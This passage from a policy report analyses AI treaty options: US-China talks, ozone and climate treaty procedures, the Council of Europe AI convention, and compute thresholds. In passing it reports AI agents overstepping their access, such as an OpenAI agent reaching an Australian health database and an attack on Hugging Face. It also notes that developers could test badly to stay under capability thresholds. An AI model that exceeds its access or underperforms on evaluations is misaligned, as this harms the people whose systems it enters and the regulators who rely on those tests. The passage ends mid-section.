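The organisation may still have a firmer legal basis than anything else proposed in 2026. States normally create international organisations by treaty, so the Shanghai agreement may bind its members once it enters into force. But a treaty that sets up a headquarters, a budget and a council need not require anyone to test a frontier model. To underpin the rules in Brussels or California, the organisation would need safety duties of its own and members outside China that host developers.

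### The two powers together

In September Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments described the outcome similarly, but the White House calls AI "super intelligence" and said China had agreed to use the term too. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

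The channel could be valuable even if the dialogue achieves little else. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test that went wrong, Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack, and Washington would need to explain quickly. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who raised a similar scenario after the OpenAI incidents.

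Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. In Xinhua's more general account, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. An American minister's television interview and a Chinese news agency's summary are weak evidence of a precise commitment, particularly on a military question.

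Before Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This overlaps with the common approach to testing that Guterres asked for a few days later, but it involves only two governments. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A framework convention could require much less of the two countries than arms control would, so they might join one even if Chan is right.

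The bilateral channel does not help other countries. On 23 September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia had signed the Finnish-Norwegian call two days earlier, but it only encourages governments to share incident reports. None of the year's appeals or agreements gave Australia a legal right to be told about such an intrusion.

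The table compares the main forums and texts as they stood in late November 2026.

| Forum or text | Members or signatories | Legally binding? | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | No | Experts, not states, are members |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN member states, with other groups taking part | No | Both; the United States at working level |
| Call for Control | 32 states and the European Commission | No | Neither among the first signatories |
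| Paris Call | 18 heads of state and government, 11 AI leaders | No | The US Treasury Secretary attended; China is not among the attendees named |
| Bridgetown Call to Action | Issued by the hosts, the UN and Barbados | No | No known commitment from either |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | The two governments | Announced as summit outcomes, not as a treaty | Both |
| White House accord | Six American technology companies | No | United States only |
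| Pax Silica | 24 signatories in June | No | Led by the United States, without China |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries signed the founding agreement | Probably, once in force, but with no known duties on frontier models | Led by China, without the United States |

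## How a framework convention develops into detailed rules

A framework convention sets up a procedure for turning general promises into binding rules. Its members accept general duties and a way of making decisions, and they add the details in later agreements. The appeals that leaders signed in 2026 make general promises about frontier AI but set up no such procedure. Villalobos and Maas's *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* contrasts framework conventions with "piecemeal" treaties, which each regulate one issue and have no mechanism for adding rules later. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties has no special rules for framework conventions, so how each one works depends largely on its own text.

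### The steps, and who must agree to each

The 1985 convention on the ozone layer is a useful model because its text sets out every step in developing detailed rules. Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet sunlight that can cause skin cancer. In the 1970s scientists began to suspect that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying this ozone.

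A framework convention begins with general duties. The *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (Centre for International Law, 1985) requires each party to take "appropriate measures" against activities that damage the ozone layer, cooperate in research, and report on what it has done, but it sets no limit on any chemical. An AI convention could require appropriate measures against catastrophic misuse without specifying who must test a model. States consent to these duties by ratifying the convention. The ozone convention needed twenty ratifications to take effect, which took three and a half years. Few governments have much reason to oppose duties this vague, so delay is more likely to come from indifference than from opposition.

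A secretariat arranges meetings and compiles the parties' reports. UNEP, the UN's environment programme, did this job at first. A secretariat can't make rules or give governments orders, so states risk little by accepting one. But the parties must agree on its finances by consensus, which lets a single government hold up the budget.

The conference of the parties first meets within a year after the convention enters into force. It reviews how the convention is working and can adopt protocols, annexes and amendments, with one vote for each state. States outside the convention can attend as observers. Under an AI convention with the same rule, American officials could follow the talks even if the United States did not join.

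The conference also reviews the science, and the result can determine whether parties have to act. The ozone convention, for example, requires parties to legislate against an activity only "should it be found" to have, or be likely to have, harmful effects. A scientific finding doesn't need anyone's consent, but governments that dislike the probable remedy can dispute the evidence or ask for more research. The UN's scientific panel could review the science for an AI convention, but its reports don't currently trigger any duty to act.

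A protocol sets specific limits. The secretariat must send the parties a proposed text at least six months before the meeting that considers it, and each state then decides separately whether to ratify. Only parties to the convention can join a protocol, and only the protocol's own parties can make decisions about it. A framework is most likely to stall at this stage, because a government can remain a party to the convention for decades without joining any protocol.

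An annex is attached to the convention or to a protocol and is legally part of it. After the parties adopt an annex, it binds every party that doesn't object in writing within six months. Lawyers call this tacit acceptance, or amendment by silence. Annexes to the ozone convention and its protocols may cover only scientific, technical and administrative matters.

### How the ozone rules tightened

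Governments adopted the ozone convention in March 1985. It laid out principles but did not require countries to control anything, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* points out. The binding limits came in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987. The convention took effect a year later, so governments had negotiated the first protocol before the conference of the parties could meet.

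New evidence probably hurried negotiators more than the procedure did. In May 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and the United Nations (2018) says discoveries about the ozone layer spurred countries to act. The convention gave negotiators agreed terms and a research programme, but it doesn't explain much of the first protocol's speed.

The Montreal Protocol's original limits, in UNEP's *Article 2*, froze each party's consumption of the main CFCs at its 1986 level, then required a cut of 20 percent from July 1993 and of 50 percent from July 1998. The procedure for changing these limits mattered more afterwards. The parties can tighten a limit on a chemical the protocol already covers by adopting an "adjustment". They must try for consensus first, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority can be enough. An adjustment normally binds every party,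 including those that voted against it, six months after the official notice. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

At a meeting in London in June 1990, the parties used both methods. The adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991, a little over eight months later, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The London Amendment took effect only in 1992, according to UNEP. The same governments adopted both at the same meeting, so most of the difference probably came from waiting for ratifications. The next adjustments, adopted in November 1992, took effect ten months later, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*.

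The adjustments ranged from tiny to drastic. In 1995 the parties replaced the words "three point one" with "two point eight" in a limit on HCFCs, a group of gases that had replaced many CFCs, according to UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. The original protocol would only have halved developed countries' CFC use by the late 1990s, but the parties later set a target of 1996 for ending it completely in those countries, according to *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*. Adding chemicals still requires ratification, and UNEP's *Amendments* lists five amendments, the latest from 2016.

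A state can be bound by a vote it lost because it accepted the adjustment procedure when it joined the protocol. Scott argues in *The Dynamic Evolution of International Environmental Law* that innovations in environmental treaties have not departed significantly from the principle that treaties depend on consent.

The 1987 text also gave large consumers of CFCs some protection by requiring the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption. The version now in force, which UNEP also publishes, replaces that requirement with a majority among developing countries and another among the remaining parties.

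Either rule would be awkward for AI. According to a UN agency's report cited in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. If votes depended on computing capacity, the two countries could probably block any change together. If the treaty instead required a majority of the countries that host frontier developers, and only those two did, each would have a veto, because a majority of two is both.

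### Why the climate rules moved more slowly

Governments adopted the climate convention in May 1992, and it took effect in March 1994. Its Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited developed countries' emissions but didn't take effect until 2005. At least 55 parties had to ratify it first, including developed countries that together produced at least 55 percent of all developed countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, the largest emitter among them, never ratified, so the protocol couldn't reach the 55 percent threshold until Russia ratified.

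The Kyoto Protocol's first emissions limits ran from 2008 to 2012. In December 2012 the parties adopted an amendment setting new limits through 2020, but three-quarters of them had to ratify it before it could take effect. It took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. The Montreal Protocol allows its parties to change such figures by adjustment, without ratification.

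*International Environmental Law and Climate Change* finds that rules on consent, entry into force and amendment hinder long-term climate commitments for all states, and that the Paris Agreement of 2015 removed at least some of these obstacles. The agreement took effect within a year. Each country must submit an emissions target but chooses the target itself, so it can promise more without waiting for anyone else to ratify. However, the other parties can't vote to make its target stricter. The agreement also didn't keep every large emitter. *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice* (Zaelke 2026) records that the United States gave notice of withdrawal in January 2025.

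Procedure explains only part of the difference between the ozone and climate treaties. Fairly few chemical companies made CFCs, and they found substitutes they could sell. Carbon dioxide comes from burning fuel in nearly every part of the economy, and that fuel is much harder to replace. According to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*, the ozone parties also gave developing countries extra time and a fund to help them comply. The parties restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the protocol as well. If negotiators had given Kyoto an adjustment procedure like Montreal's, many governments would probably have refused to join.

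Only a few companies build frontier AI models, just as only a few made CFCs. But a refrigerator works about as well without CFCs, whereas a model's skill at finding software flaws helps both defenders and attackers, so a developer can't easily remove the dangerous capability and keep the useful one. Developers and their customers would therefore lose far more under a treaty that limited capabilities than under one that required testing or incident reports.

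Measurement is also harder for AI. Governments could estimate the harm from each CFC well by counting tonnes, but counting training compute gives them only a rough guide to what a model can do. Finally, the United States backed the Montreal Protocol, while its present government rejects global governance of AI. If the US government dropped its opposition, rules on testing and reporting could perhaps tighten the way the ozone limits did, but limits on capability look more like the climate case.

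### What consensus costs

Talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, show how much the decision rule matters. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 framework convention that 128 countries have ratified. These countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

Before a week-long meeting in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, campaigners said most countries supported work toward a new treaty and accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. The meeting ended on 21 November with a mandate to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment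 to make it binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to start by the end of 2026. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had agreed to keep talking "for the 14th year".

A majority vote would have let the other countries start writing a treaty, though Russia and the United States could each have avoided being bound by refusing to ratify it. In the 1990s, states that couldn't get a full ban on anti-personnel mines through this convention negotiated one elsewhere, which became the Ottawa treaty of 1997. Russia, China and the United States have never joined it. An AI convention that worked by consensus would give these powers a reason to take part, but it would also let them block rules that everyone else wanted.

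The table applies the main rules to an imagined AI treaty with 120 parties, all present and voting. The majorities and time limits come from the ozone agreements.

| Decision rule | What a change needs | Whom it binds | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No party objects | No one, if the result is a new treaty that states have yet to ratify | Autonomous weapons talks |
| Qualified majority, then ratification | 90 votes, then 90 ratifications | Only the states that ratify | Amendments to the ozone convention |
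| Qualified majority, then silence | 90 votes, then a six-month wait | Every party that doesn't object in time | Annexes to the ozone convention |
| Qualified majority alone | 80 votes, including majorities of both developing and other countries | All 120 parties | Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol |

Suppose 30 of the 120 parties opposed a stricter test for frontier models. Under consensus, the proposal would fail. As an amendment or an annex, it could pass with the other 90 votes, but the 30 could stay out of it. An adjustment would bind the 30 too, if a majority in each group of countries supported it.

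### Two proposals for AI

Villalobos and Maas argue that a framework convention may be the most workable treaty for AI. They worry that current politics could otherwise produce two separate treaties. The United States and its allies might agree on model safety, while excluded countries, perhaps led by China, might agree on sharing AI's benefits. A single convention could include a general duty on both subjects and leave the details to protocols. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China leads, somewhat resembles the second group they feared.

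Their other main argument is flexibility. They cite the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that a new technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects. Multilateral treaties are hard to amend, so a detailed treaty written early could lock in mistakes for decades. Under a framework convention, countries could wait for better evidence before adopting protocols, and governments that want stricter rules could pass their own laws in the meantime.

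Villalobos and Maas also admit that framework conventions have serious drawbacks. Governments may do only the minimum, or ratify the convention and refuse its protocols. The treaty could then create an illusion of regulation and crowd out something better. Protocols can also take a very long time. The two main ones under the Convention on Biological Diversity took effect ten and twenty-one years after the convention did. Villalobos and Maas also cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück's warning that states often choose a framework because they are deadlocked, and that the same deadlock can return when they negotiate a protocol.

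To reduce these risks, Villalobos and Maas recommend a hybrid, with detailed duties where states already agree and general ones elsewhere. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste did this by regulating transport in detail and leaving liability to a protocol. Their proposed AI convention would include compliance verification from the start, or at least a basic system that the conference of the parties could develop without a protocol. It would list protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps by set dates, and could make access to markets or to AI's benefits depend on compliance.

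Their argument is weakest on where states already agree. They rely partly on 2024 UN resolutions calling for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, which nearly any government can support. One ban they suggest, on highly advanced systems capable of longer-range planning, might well cover AI agents that companies already sell, so the United States and China seem unlikely to accept it. Incident reporting seems a better candidate for the first detailed duty. The EU and several US states already require it in some form, and the United States and China have agreed on a channel for it. Deadlines for protocols would help less, because they would oblige states to negotiate but not to agree.

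Camelli and de Mooij, of New York University's Center on International Cooperation, proposed a text that looks similar but would have much less legal force. Their Global AI Governance Roadmap of January 2026 would be one instrument with six annexes:

- evaluation of frontier models;
- the integrity of public information;
- access to computing power, data and skills;
- the use of AI by public administrations;
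- interoperability between national rules;
- coordination among international institutions.

Governments would spend six months on the scope, a year on the content, and six months negotiating a final text for the UN General Assembly. The fifth annex, the most relevant to overlapping laws, would set a minimum standard for documentation and offer templates for mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's tests or certificates in place of its own.

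The smallest version that Camelli and de Mooij consider viable would present its annexes as "frameworks rather than binding obligations". It would therefore be a shared reference, unlike the ozone convention, whose annexes bind the parties. One of the proposed annexes is a declaration, another is a set of guidelines, and the last is a paper listing options. Governments could at least update such texts without ratification.

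Camelli and de Mooij argue that work on climate, migration and health advanced only after states combined scattered efforts into a single agreement with annexes. Climate is a poor example because its main commitments came in the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, separate treaties that each needed ratification.

### Whether annexes can keep up with AI

A common objection to a framework convention is that AI changes faster than states can ratify protocols, and the dates of past protocols support it. The Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years to take effect. Even the Montreal Protocol took over fifteen months, and in that time AI agents' capacity for software tasks would double two to four times at the rate the UN's scientific panel found.

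Supporters can point out that the ozone rules don't require states to ratify changes to an annex. Those changes still take about a year, because a proposal must circulate for six months before the vote and the parties then have six months to object. At the panel's rate, a year is roughly two or three doublings. Negotiators could choose shorter periods for AI, but small governments would then have little time to work out what they were accepting.

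The limits on what an annex can contain are harder to get around. A list of tests for whether a model helps with biological weapons and a form for incident reports are clearly technical, but a new duty to let outsiders test a company's internal models is not. Under the Centre for International Law's text, an annex that involves amending the treaty can't take effect until the amendment does.

Lowering a compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations changes a single number, but it could bring many more developers under the treaty. The ozone negotiators set different procedures for different kinds of change. They used adjustments to tighten limits but required ratification to add new chemicals, even though the lists of chemicals are in annexes.

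A party can also opt out of an annex. If the United States objected to the lower threshold, its obligations would not change, and the threshold would not apply to many of the developers it was meant to cover. An adjustment procedure would prevent this, but it would make the United States less likely to join.

Annexes are therefore a good way to update duties that states have already accepted. A protocol could require independent testing above a compute threshold, list the tests in an annex, and let the parties adjust the threshold by vote. When researchers found a better test for loss of control, the parties could add it within about a year. But states would first have to ratify the protocol containing the testing duty, and an annex can't speed that up. Governments that doubt a protocol would ever follow might do better to put the duty in the convention itself, even if fewer states then joined.

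## The Council of Europe convention as a test case

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It is the first binding international treaty on AI, although it has yet to take effect. The organisation's members wrote it with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, but not China. It covers AI in general, unlike the frontier treaty that people called for in 2026, but its drafters had to settle many of the same questions, such as what to ask of companies and how to fit in with the EU's AI Act.

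### What parties must do

The Council of Europe (2024) convention defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, "that may influence physical or virtual environments". An AI agent built on a frontier model fits this definition, but so does a program that ranks job applicants. The definition has no compute or capability threshold, so it doesn't single out the most capable models. The Council of Europe describes the treaty as technology-neutral "in order to stand the test of time", and the definition should indeed last.

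Parties must follow seven principles: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. For most of these, each party must "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, so a country whose laws are already adequate may not have to change anything.

The duties are clearest where a public authority makes a decision about a person. Suppose a city uses an AI system to decide who gets housing benefit, and it turns someone down. If the system could significantly affect human rights, the government must make sure that its use is documented and that the person can get enough information to contest the decision and has somewhere to complain. Even here, a party to the treaty must provide remedies only to the extent that its other international obligations require them. In *The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention*, Doughty Street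 Chambers, a group of London barristers, says the treaty mostly uses the language of encouragement "rather than precisely drawn legal rights".

Article 16 comes closest to what people want from a frontier treaty. Each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must account for the severity and likelihood of harm, apply throughout a system's life, and include monitoring and documentation. They must also require testing, "where appropriate", before a system's first use and after significant changes. Each party decides for itself which uses of AI are incompatible with human rights, and must assess whether to ban or suspend them.

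A model that could help someone make a pathogen threatens people's lives, so Article 16 arguably applies to it. But the article doesn't specify who should do the testing, which abilities to look for, or what should happen after a bad result. A government that left all of this to the developer could claim to have complied.

### The choice over private companies

Parties must apply the convention to their public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, including a frontier developer selling to the public, Article 3 requires a party only to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. A party can do this by applying the convention's principles and duties to these companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it later.

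Governments have already chosen different ways to cover private companies under the treaty, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. Norway declared that it will apply the treaty's duties to private companies, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose to take other appropriate measures instead. If Norway and Ukraine both ratified, Norway would be obliged to the other parties to set risk-management rules for its companies, while Ukraine might offer a voluntary code as its appropriate measure. The other parties could object, but the treaty sets no minimum standard for them to cite.

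This choice was a compromise between the EU and the United States. The EU wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a party opted out, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a Global Public Policy Institute study that draws on interviews about the negotiations. The United States would accept binding rules only for the public sector and its contractors, partly because the Biden administration had little authority to regulate private AI without Congress. Canada, Japan and Britain backed the American position.

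Early drafts covered both public and private actors, but the July 2023 draft did not. Hoxtell notes that company representatives attended far fewer plenary meetings after its release. They had realised that the treaty would create no new direct obligations for them.

### Security, defence and research

The convention doesn't cover national defence. Parties also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that these activities respect international law and democratic institutions. A government could therefore exempt an intelligence agency's use of a frontier model from the rules it adopts under the convention, though its other human rights treaties would still apply.

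The United States, which had resisted rules for companies, wanted the convention to cover national security. According to Hoxtell, American officials reasoned that this would prevent countries such as China from joining while exempting their security services. The EU's member states had insisted on a similar exemption in the AI Act, so they had not given the European Commission a mandate to agree.

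The convention also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception might cover the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because breaking into another company's datasets could affect people's privacy. But the United States has not ratified the convention, and even if it did, it could choose "other appropriate measures" for OpenAI.

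One duty does extend to research. Article 25 requires parties to exchange relevant information, "as appropriate", about AI developments that may significantly affect human rights, including risks that arise in research or in the private sector. If Australia and the United States were both parties, Australia could cite it when asking what the US government knew about the OpenAI agent that accessed Australia's health statistics. But "as appropriate" would give American officials plenty of room to refuse, and the article sets no deadline.

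### The conference and the amendment rule

Once the treaty takes effect, its members will meet in a Conference of the Parties. The conference can interpret the text, recommend how to apply it, hold public hearings and help settle disputes amicably. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. Each must also have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. The conference can't fine anyone or order a government to change its laws, so it would mostly have to persuade governments by comparing what they do.

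The convention is much harder to change than the Montreal Protocol's ozone rules. The Committee of Ministers, made up of the Council of Europe's member governments, must approve an amendment, and every party must then accept it. Canada and Japan have no vote on the committee, but as parties, either could block an amendment by not accepting it. The convention has no procedure for technical annexes and no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's adjustments. Its preamble allows for "further instruments" on specific issues, which could include a protocol on frontier AI, but sets no timetable for negotiating one.

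### One ratification in two years

By June 2026 the convention had 20 signatories: fourteen Council of Europe members, the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The EU ratified it on 15 May. The European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the vote before ratification as 455 in favour and 101 against, with 74 abstentions. In late September the EU was still the only signatory to have ratified, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

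Five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, must ratify the treaty before it can take effect. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it isn't a member state. All 27 EU countries are member states, but under the EU's current plan they will not join separately. So at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from members outside the EU, such as Britain, Norway or Switzerland. The treaty then takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification. Even if four more signatories had ratified in December 2026, it would not have taken effect until 1 April 2027.

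Five ratifications is a low threshold, so the delay needs explaining. Part of the delay is routine. North Macedonia signed in May 2026, and Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција* reports that it will now analyse the treaty and adapt its national law before ratifying. Portfolio, summarising an essay by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, adds a political reason. Governments may be wary of a conference that could gradually narrow their freedom to regulate, especially if their competitors haven't accepted the same duties.

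Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty, but for now states mainly use it to show what they support. Signatories must already refrain from defeating its purpose, but that purpose is so general that only an extreme measure would clearly defeat it.

The United States signed the convention on the day it opened for signature, under Joe Biden. Ratification under Donald Trump looks very unlikely, since his administration rejects global governance of AI and has rescinded the executive order that matched the American negotiating position. The only reservation the convention allows might help a later president ratify it. A country with a federal system can limit its obligations to those that fit its division of powers. Its central government would still have to comply, but would only have to encourage its states to do so on matters they control.

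### Living beside the AI Act

Article 27 of the convention contains a disconnection clause, a provision that lets some of a treaty's parties apply their own common rules among themselves. EU members that are parties must apply EU law in their dealings with each other where it covers the subject. If France, Germany and Japan were all parties, France and Germany would settle a disagreement about a German company's AI system under the AI Act where it applied, while France and Japan would use the convention. EU members must still respect the convention's purpose and apply it fully towards other parties.

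The clause currently hardly matters, because no EU country plans to become a party. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), only the Union may conclude the treaty because it overlaps so much with the AI Act. The decision has much the same result as the clause, since under it the convention will take effect inside the EU "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law.

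The EU also wants 27 votes in the conference, one for each member state. If the treaty took effect with only five parties, the EU would have 27 of the 31 votes, and if all the current signatories ratified, it would still have 27 of 46. The parties must adopt the conference's rules by consensus, so any of them could block this arrangement. If one did, the European Commission is to propose that the member states join as well, and the disconnection clause would start to matter.

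The EU's own law shaped the convention from the start. Hoxtell reports that Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks in 2022 until they had a mandate, because the EU was still working out the AI Act. They later accepted a vaguer treaty in the hope that more countries would join. They knew that the AI Act would apply in Europe anyway and that complying with it would satisfy the convention.

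The treaty therefore adds very little inside the EU. It would matter if a later European legislature repealed most of the AI Act, because the EU would still be bound to the other parties to keep measures on risk and remedies. But these could be much weaker than the present rules, and the EU could leave the treaty at about three months' notice. The convention could change more in countries with little AI law of their own, but none of them has ratified it. A frontier treaty might have similarly little effect if it required no more than the strongest regional regime already does and let everyone else choose how much to do.

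### The case for flexibility and the case against

Thomas Schneider, who chaired the negotiations, argued that AI governance had to be "binding yet flexible", so that countries could adapt the duties to their own legal systems. Germany, France and several other EU states thought it more important to attract many countries than to write an ambitious text that few would join. Without these concessions, the United States would not have signed.

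Civil society groups answered that the concessions removed what mattered most. They argued that most of AI's risks to human rights come from private companies, and that governments could use the national security exemption to cover up abuses. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* calls the arrangement for companies a "get-out clause" and suggests that UN negotiations on AI may not produce a binding treaty. The convention is mixed evidence for that prediction. Its negotiators agreed on a binding text, but they were fairly like-minded, and UN talks would include China and Russia.

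Hoxtell judges the convention by three criteria, including robustness and effectiveness. Hoxtell considers it fairly robust to political and technological change, because general principles should outlast particular technologies, but expects the exemptions for most private activity and for national security to limit its effectiveness.

The third criterion is democratic quality. Governments kept companies and civil society groups out of the drafting group and classified its documents, so the excluded organizations had trouble consulting their own members. Officials said these restrictions made the talks faster and more candid. The excluded organizations still won some changes, including the requirement in Article 16 to assess AI's impact on human rights. Hoxtell thinks limited participation and China's absence weakened the treaty's legitimacy, but sees promise in future public participation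 and in the treaty's openness to countries worldwide.

The verdict on effectiveness seems right, although "exemption" is a little strong for private companies, since every party must address them in some way. The verdict on robustness looks too generous a year later. Flexible wording was supposed to bring in many countries, but while several have signed, only one party has ratified the convention, and it needed the treaty least. The amendment rule will also make the convention hard to adapt if its principles prove too vague.

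The treaty also limits who can join. States that helped draft it can sign now, but others, such as China, India and Brazil, can join only after it takes effect, and only if every party agrees to invite them.

### What kind of foundation it is

In practice, the convention does not work as superior law, even where a constitution ranks it above ordinary statutes, because most of its articles require governments to adopt measures and give a judge little to enforce against a company. In form, it sets a common minimum, since Article 22 allows parties to protect people more than the treaty requires. That minimum is low, and it does not apply until the treaty takes effect.

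The convention is more useful as a shared reference. Its definition of an AI system closely matches the one in the EU's AI Act, so a country that copied it would use much the same terms as the EU. In November 2024 the drafting committee also published HUDERIA, a method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments can use the definition and HUDERIA without ratifying the convention.

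The convention has no duties specific to frontier models. It doesn't require independent evaluation, protection of model weights against theft, or incident reports by a deadline. The European Parliament seems to want something more. In November 2026 the Parliament, which had approved the convention in March, called for an international agreement on technologies with global security implications, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*.

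## What the treaty would regulate, and for how long

A treaty aimed at frontier models would have to be more specific than the Council of Europe's convention. It would need to define a trigger (the fact about a model or its developer that brings a duty into force), the duty itself, and how the agreement ends. Researchers have drafted several such treaties. Some would have governments test large models, while the strictest would ban new models above a size that many existing ones already exceed.

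### What could trigger a duty

Most treaty proposals made since 2023 rely on training compute to decide which models to regulate, according to a review by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), *International Agreements on AI Safety*. A regulator can estimate compute before training starts, from the number of chips, their speed and the planned time, so a duty can apply before the model exists. The proposed thresholds are mostly far lower than those in current law, which are 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU and 10²⁶ in California. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggest 10²¹, Tolga Bilge 10²³, Robert Trager and colleagues 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵.

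*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four ways developers can get around a compute threshold, drawn from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, and spending more compute when the model runs. The last needs no extra training, and none of the thresholds Ansari examined counts the compute used to run a model. A model that attempts a problem a hundred times and picks the best answer can sometimes match a larger model that attempts it once. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that reasons for longer.

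**Measured capability** is closer to what governments worry about. Evaluators measure it by giving the model tasks, such as breaking into a test network. However, Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes to the prompts can change the results a lot, so a developer could stay under the threshold by testing badly. Evaluators also need a model to test, so this trigger can't stop a company from training a dangerous one.

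Tests also go out of date quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) observes that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning the best models score too highly for the test to tell them apart. The dangers being tested for last longer. A model that can shut down a power grid will be just as dangerous in 2030, even if evaluators need a new test to detect that ability.

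**Developer size** usually means revenue, as in the American state laws. Regulators can check revenue in company accounts, and a revenue threshold goes out of date slowly and spares small firms the cost of compliance. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A government laboratory may have none, so a treaty with only this trigger could cover OpenAI and miss a military project with a better model. A company could also avoid the threshold by training its model through a small subsidiary, unless the treaty counted the revenue of the whole corporate group, as California does. Revenue seems more useful for deciding how heavy a developer's duties should be than for deciding which developers the treaty covers.

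**Possession of chips** is a separate trigger from training compute because a data centre's owner can use it to run models as well as train them, as Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), sets the lowest threshold of this kind. It covers any linked set of AI chips with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would have to keep these chips in a declared facility under international monitoring.

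An owner could try to avoid this by splitting a large cluster into many small ones and training a model across them. The draft forbids networking small clusters into a larger one or moving chips between sites to defeat monitoring. The ban may be hard to enforce if methods for training over ordinary internet connections improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters as well.

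These triggers work better together. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) concludes that compute and capability thresholds have different functions and can't replace each other. Regulators can use compute to choose which models to examine, then use the results to decide what the developer must do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that regulators could use test results to decide where to set the compute threshold.

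### Why a fixed compute line goes out of date

Better model designs, training methods and data keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given ability. Suppose a model needs 10²⁶ FLOP to reach some dangerous ability, and that requirement falls threefold each year. After two years, a model would need only a ninth as much, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A threshold of 10²⁶ would miss this later model, although it is just as dangerous. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would still cover it, but about a month later new models could reach the same ability below that threshold too.

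The speed of this decline is uncertain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of 2.83-fold a year, which is close to the figure in the example. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold by a different method, but part of its calculation relies on only two families of models. Barnett gives a range from threefold to sixtyfold. The table shows how much the rate matters for an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today.

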